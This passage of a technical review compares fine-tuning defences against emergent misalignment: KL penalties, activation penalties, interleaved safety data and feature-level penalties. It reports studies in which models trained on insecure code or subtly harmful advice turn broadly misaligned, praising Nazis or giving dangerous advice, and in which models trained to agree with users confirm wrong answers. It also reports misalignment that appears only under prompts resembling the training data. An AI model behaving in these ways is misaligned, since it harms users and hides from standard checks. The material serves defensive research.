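| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 |

The smallest coefficient made little difference, while the largest halved the average change. The largest also reversed some of the improvements from fine-tuning, as expected from a penalty that treats all changes alike.

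Reinforcement learning on the same tasks changed the alignment scores by 1.53 points on average, compared with 4.96 points for supervised fine-tuning. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2.29 points in the table, because they cover all four models and average each score over the two tasks, which lets opposite changes cancel. Relative to supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning reduced the average change by about 69%, compared with 51% for the strongest KL penalty. The reinforcement learning runs also used a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005.

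Elcock and colleagues trained each model once per setting, and they don't report how well the models trained with a KL penalty learned maths or programming. The penalty may have reduced alignment changes partly because the models learned less.

### Training on subtly harmful advice

Emergent misalignment is a harder test of the penalty than training on harmless maths and code. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

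Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for protections that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on one of four datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security, each with about 5,400 subtly harmful answers. They then asked the model general questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored each response for alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They also asked the model held-out questions from the training field to see whether it had learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

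The narrow behaviour stands in for whatever a customer legitimately wants to teach, so the ideal method would leave it intact and prevent the harm from spreading. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses at different strengths of a KL penalty computed on the harmful training examples.

| KL coefficient | Law, general questions | Law, legal questions | Medicine, general questions | Medicine, medical questions |
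|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 | 6.6 |

Each figure comes from a single run. In their main comparison of methods, Kaczér and colleagues report 2.2% and 8.7% for the legal data at a coefficient of 0.1, instead of 3.0% and 9.2%. The differences give a rough idea of the noise.

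The penalty may have reduced general misalignment merely by slowing learning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models usually become more misaligned as their loss on the harmful training data falls. They tried several learning-rate schedules, and none gave much better alignment at a similar loss. On the legal data, slower learning could explain part of the penalty's effect, since a coefficient of 0.1 also removed more than half of the narrow behaviour.

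On the medical data, a KL coefficient of 0.03 halved general misalignment, but the model gave as much bad medical advice as before. The pattern was even clearer on the code dataset, where the same coefficient reduced general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% but the share of insecure answers to coding questions only from 51.6% to 50.2%. This is probably because the ordinary loss counteracts the penalty on questions like those in the training data. On unrelated questions, nothing in the data rewards harmful answers, so a weak penalty can be enough to prevent them.

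Kaczér and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen2.5-32B. Without a KL penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 41% of general questions after training on the legal data and 35% after training on the medical data. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 lowered these rates to 5.8% and 2.5%. It also reduced what the model learned from the legal data about as much as it had in the smaller model, with misaligned answers to legal questions falling from 31% to 8%.

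It is less clear how often the problem arises without any protection. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and more often in larger ones. In their runs it appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier could often avoid it. Elcock and colleagues, by contrast, saw large changes in alignment by the time a model had learned its task, and doubt that early stopping would prevent them. The two results may concern different things, since Schreiber and Goldstein trained on harmful examples and Elcock and colleagues trained on ordinary maths and code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, report that emergent misalignment depends heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had found that a little further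 training quickly restores good behaviour, but this effect largely disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length.

### What the penalty cost in learning

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a protection also interferes with harmless tasks. They invented a task that contradicts what a model already knows, in which it must simplify arithmetic expressions whose operators have swapped meanings. If plus and times trade places, for example, 4 + 2 equals 8. They also tried ordinary arithmetic and reading questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a KL coefficient of 0.1.

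| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Plus and times swapped | 0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Harder swap | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| All four operators changed | 0 | 37.7 | 0 |
| Questions in Faroese | 0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators, but it did slightly better in Faroese than the model trained without it. Five repeats of training on the Faroese questions without the penalty averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the improvement is larger than the usual variation between those runs. There were no published repeats with the KL penalty.

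The contrast makes sense if the reference model's predictions are confident for the old arithmetic and uncertain for Faroese. If the reference model gives "8" a probability of one in a million after "4 + 2 =", making that token certain produces a reverse KL of 13.8 nats. Doing the same for a Faroese word that already has a probability of 5% produces only 3 nats. A KL penalty therefore discourages a model from contradicting the reference model's confident predictions much more than from becoming confident where the reference model was uncertain.

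This doesn't fully explain why the model learned nothing. If training can set the probability of "8" freely, the loss with a coefficient of 0.1 is lowest when that probability is about 0.91 with a forward KL penalty, or 0.69 with a reverse one, so the objective allows the model to learn the new rule. Perhaps one pass through the data was too short to reach the optimum, or the penalty was stronger than its coefficient suggests, which would happen if the program summed it over tokens but averaged the ordinary loss. The experiment shows that this penalty kept the model from learning the task, but the model might learn it with a different coefficient or longer training.

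Kaczér and colleagues also measured how much the penalty hinders reinforcement learning, this time with three runs per setting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics and tested it on 100 held-out problems. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% with a coefficient of 0.1, and to 78% with 0.3. With a coefficient of 1, it fell to 61%.

### Penalties on activations and extra safety data

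The same study compared the KL penalty with several alternatives. One, an activation penalty called LDIFS, adds up the squared differences between the two models' internal values at every fifth layer. Another, interleaving, adds harmless questions with good answers to the training data. The study added an amount equal to 5% of the original data.

The researchers also developed a way to select the examples to interleave. They scored each candidate by how much less probable its answer was under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model, then chose the highest-scoring ones. Many of these were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the final version excludes refusals. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained on the dataset under test.

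These are the average percentages over the four harmful datasets for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training field | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

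Selected interleaving prevented nearly all the general misalignment, left the narrow behaviour intact and didn't interfere with learning the swapped operators. The KL penalty's clearest advantage was coherence. In the 32-billion-weight model, a 5% share of selected data no longer matched the KL penalty, with average general misalignment of 4.5% against 2.8%. Raising the share to 20% lowered misalignment to 0.8%.

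LDIFS had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence against activation penalties in general. Results hardly changed as its coefficient rose from 0.01 to 1, so even the highest value may have been far too low. LDIFS also treats all internal changes alike. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, had much better results with a penalty on just 20 internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. They found candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activations into many separate features. They then tested whether strengthening each candidate made a normal model misaligned and whether weakening it repaired a misaligned one.

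During fine-tuning, BLOCK-EM penalises these 20 features only when they move in the harmful direction. Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, general misalignment fell by 93%, while the narrow behaviour fell by 4%. At comparable levels of narrow learning, the method prevented more misalignment than a KL penalty did. Penalising randomly chosen features didn't work as well. But misalignment gradually returned over several epochs, apparently because other features came to serve the same purpose.

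A KL penalty can be applied to only some tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that a uniform KL penalty either failed to preserve refusals or prevented the model from learning its task, depending on its strength. They therefore looked for tokens that an instruction-tuned model favours more than its pretrained version does when answering harmful questions. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Raising the scores of 50 such tokens in a pretrained Qwen model reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had no such effect. Their training method penalises changes in the probabilities of safety tokens and barely constrains the others. This preserved refusals with little loss in task accuracy. The method would not protect honesty or any other behaviour that doesn't depend on those tokens.

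The good results for interleaving also need caution, because Kaczér and colleagues' general questions could miss misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25% when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With 20% insecure code, the rate under that instruction was still 22%. The harmless examples had taught the model when to behave well, but had not removed the bad behaviour.

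Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty. The protection it gives may not last. Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that after training with a KL penalty, a little more training without it was enough for misalignment to spread.

### Which inputs to measure the divergence on

Elcock et al. and Kaczér et al. computed the divergence on the task data, so at every position the penalty opposed the learning driven by the ordinary loss. A developer can avoid this direct conflict by measuring the divergence on other inputs.

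In 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tested seven ways of using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to prevent general misalignment. Adding the examples to the training data prevented it only when they were weighted so heavily that they interfered with learning the task. A KL penalty measured on the same examples gave a better balance between preventing misalignment and learning the task. It also did better than more elaborate methods, including a penalty on internal activations.

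The same 300 examples protect the model better when they are used to measure its divergence from the original than when it is trained on their answers. The ordinary loss on an example is lowest when the model reproduces the stored answer. These answers came from another source, and some were not especially good, so learning them also changed the model. A KL penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities are the same as before, whatever the quality of the stored answer.

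Interleaving extra data during fine-tuning would be much closer to a KL penalty if the original model had written the answers, because supervised fine-tuning on fresh samples from that model minimises the forward KL on those prompts. Training on a few stored samples gives a noisy version of that penalty. Kaczér and colleagues tried interleaving answers written by the original model. With 5% extra data, this prevented about as much misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B as random interleaving with other answers, and the responses were more coherent.

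The 2025 experiments also suggest that protective examples work best when they are close to the threatened behaviour. The researchers trained Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model learned to agree with users, and began to confirm wrong answers about other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. Protective examples in which an assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities did not stop the model from confirming wrong divisors; only examples about divisors did. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact reach of the protection is uncertain.

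A penalty on the task data seems to protect the model's behaviour on a wider range of inputs than a penalty on alignment examples. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, a divergence measured only on legal or medical questions also protected the model's answers to everyday questions. This is probably because the penalty weakens the update that the harmful examples produce, which reduces its side effects on all inputs, including those nobody thought to test. A penalty on alignment examples constrains the update only where it would change the answers to those examples or similar ones.

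Applying the KL penalty to a broad sample of text means developers don't have to guess which behaviours are at risk. If the original training data are unavailable, the model can generate a substitute. For *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They generated a broad sample by giving the original model only the token that marks the beginning of a text. A KL penalty on this sample, or on a public substitute for the pretraining data, almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge. Ordinary training on public text made the loss worse than using no protection, which matches the result with the 300 alignment examples. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) also uses text generated from an empty prompt, but trains the model on it directly to approximate the forward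 KL.

These results concern knowledge, and it isn't clear that they carry over to alignment. Text that a model writes without a prompt seldom contains a dangerous request, so the average divergence could stay small while refusals disappear. To preserve refusals, a developer would need to add such requests to the sample.

The choices can also be combined. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) measured the KL divergence on the task data and added ordinary training on web text. This preserved the general knowledge of Qwen models without hindering the new tasks. In reinforcement learning, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on maths and then on chat. During the chat training, the KL penalty applied only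 to a store of at most 512 maths prompts.

These recommendations are tentative because none of the experiments compared task data, alignment examples and a broad sample on the same model and task. If the new task mostly agrees with what the model already does, as with ordinary maths or an unfamiliar language, a weak penalty on the task data is a sensible default. It needs no extra data and can protect behaviour that nobody listed. If the task requires the model to contradict its confident predictions, a penalty on the task data is likely to obstruct learning. In that case, a better option is to measure the divergence on a broad sample with many prompts about the behaviours that matter most.

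If the penalty does not cover the task data, a model can stay close to the original on alignment examples and still change freely on prompts that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested such prompts and found misalignment that the standard questions had missed. A developer who measures the divergence on other data should therefore also test the model on ordinary questions written in the style of the training data.
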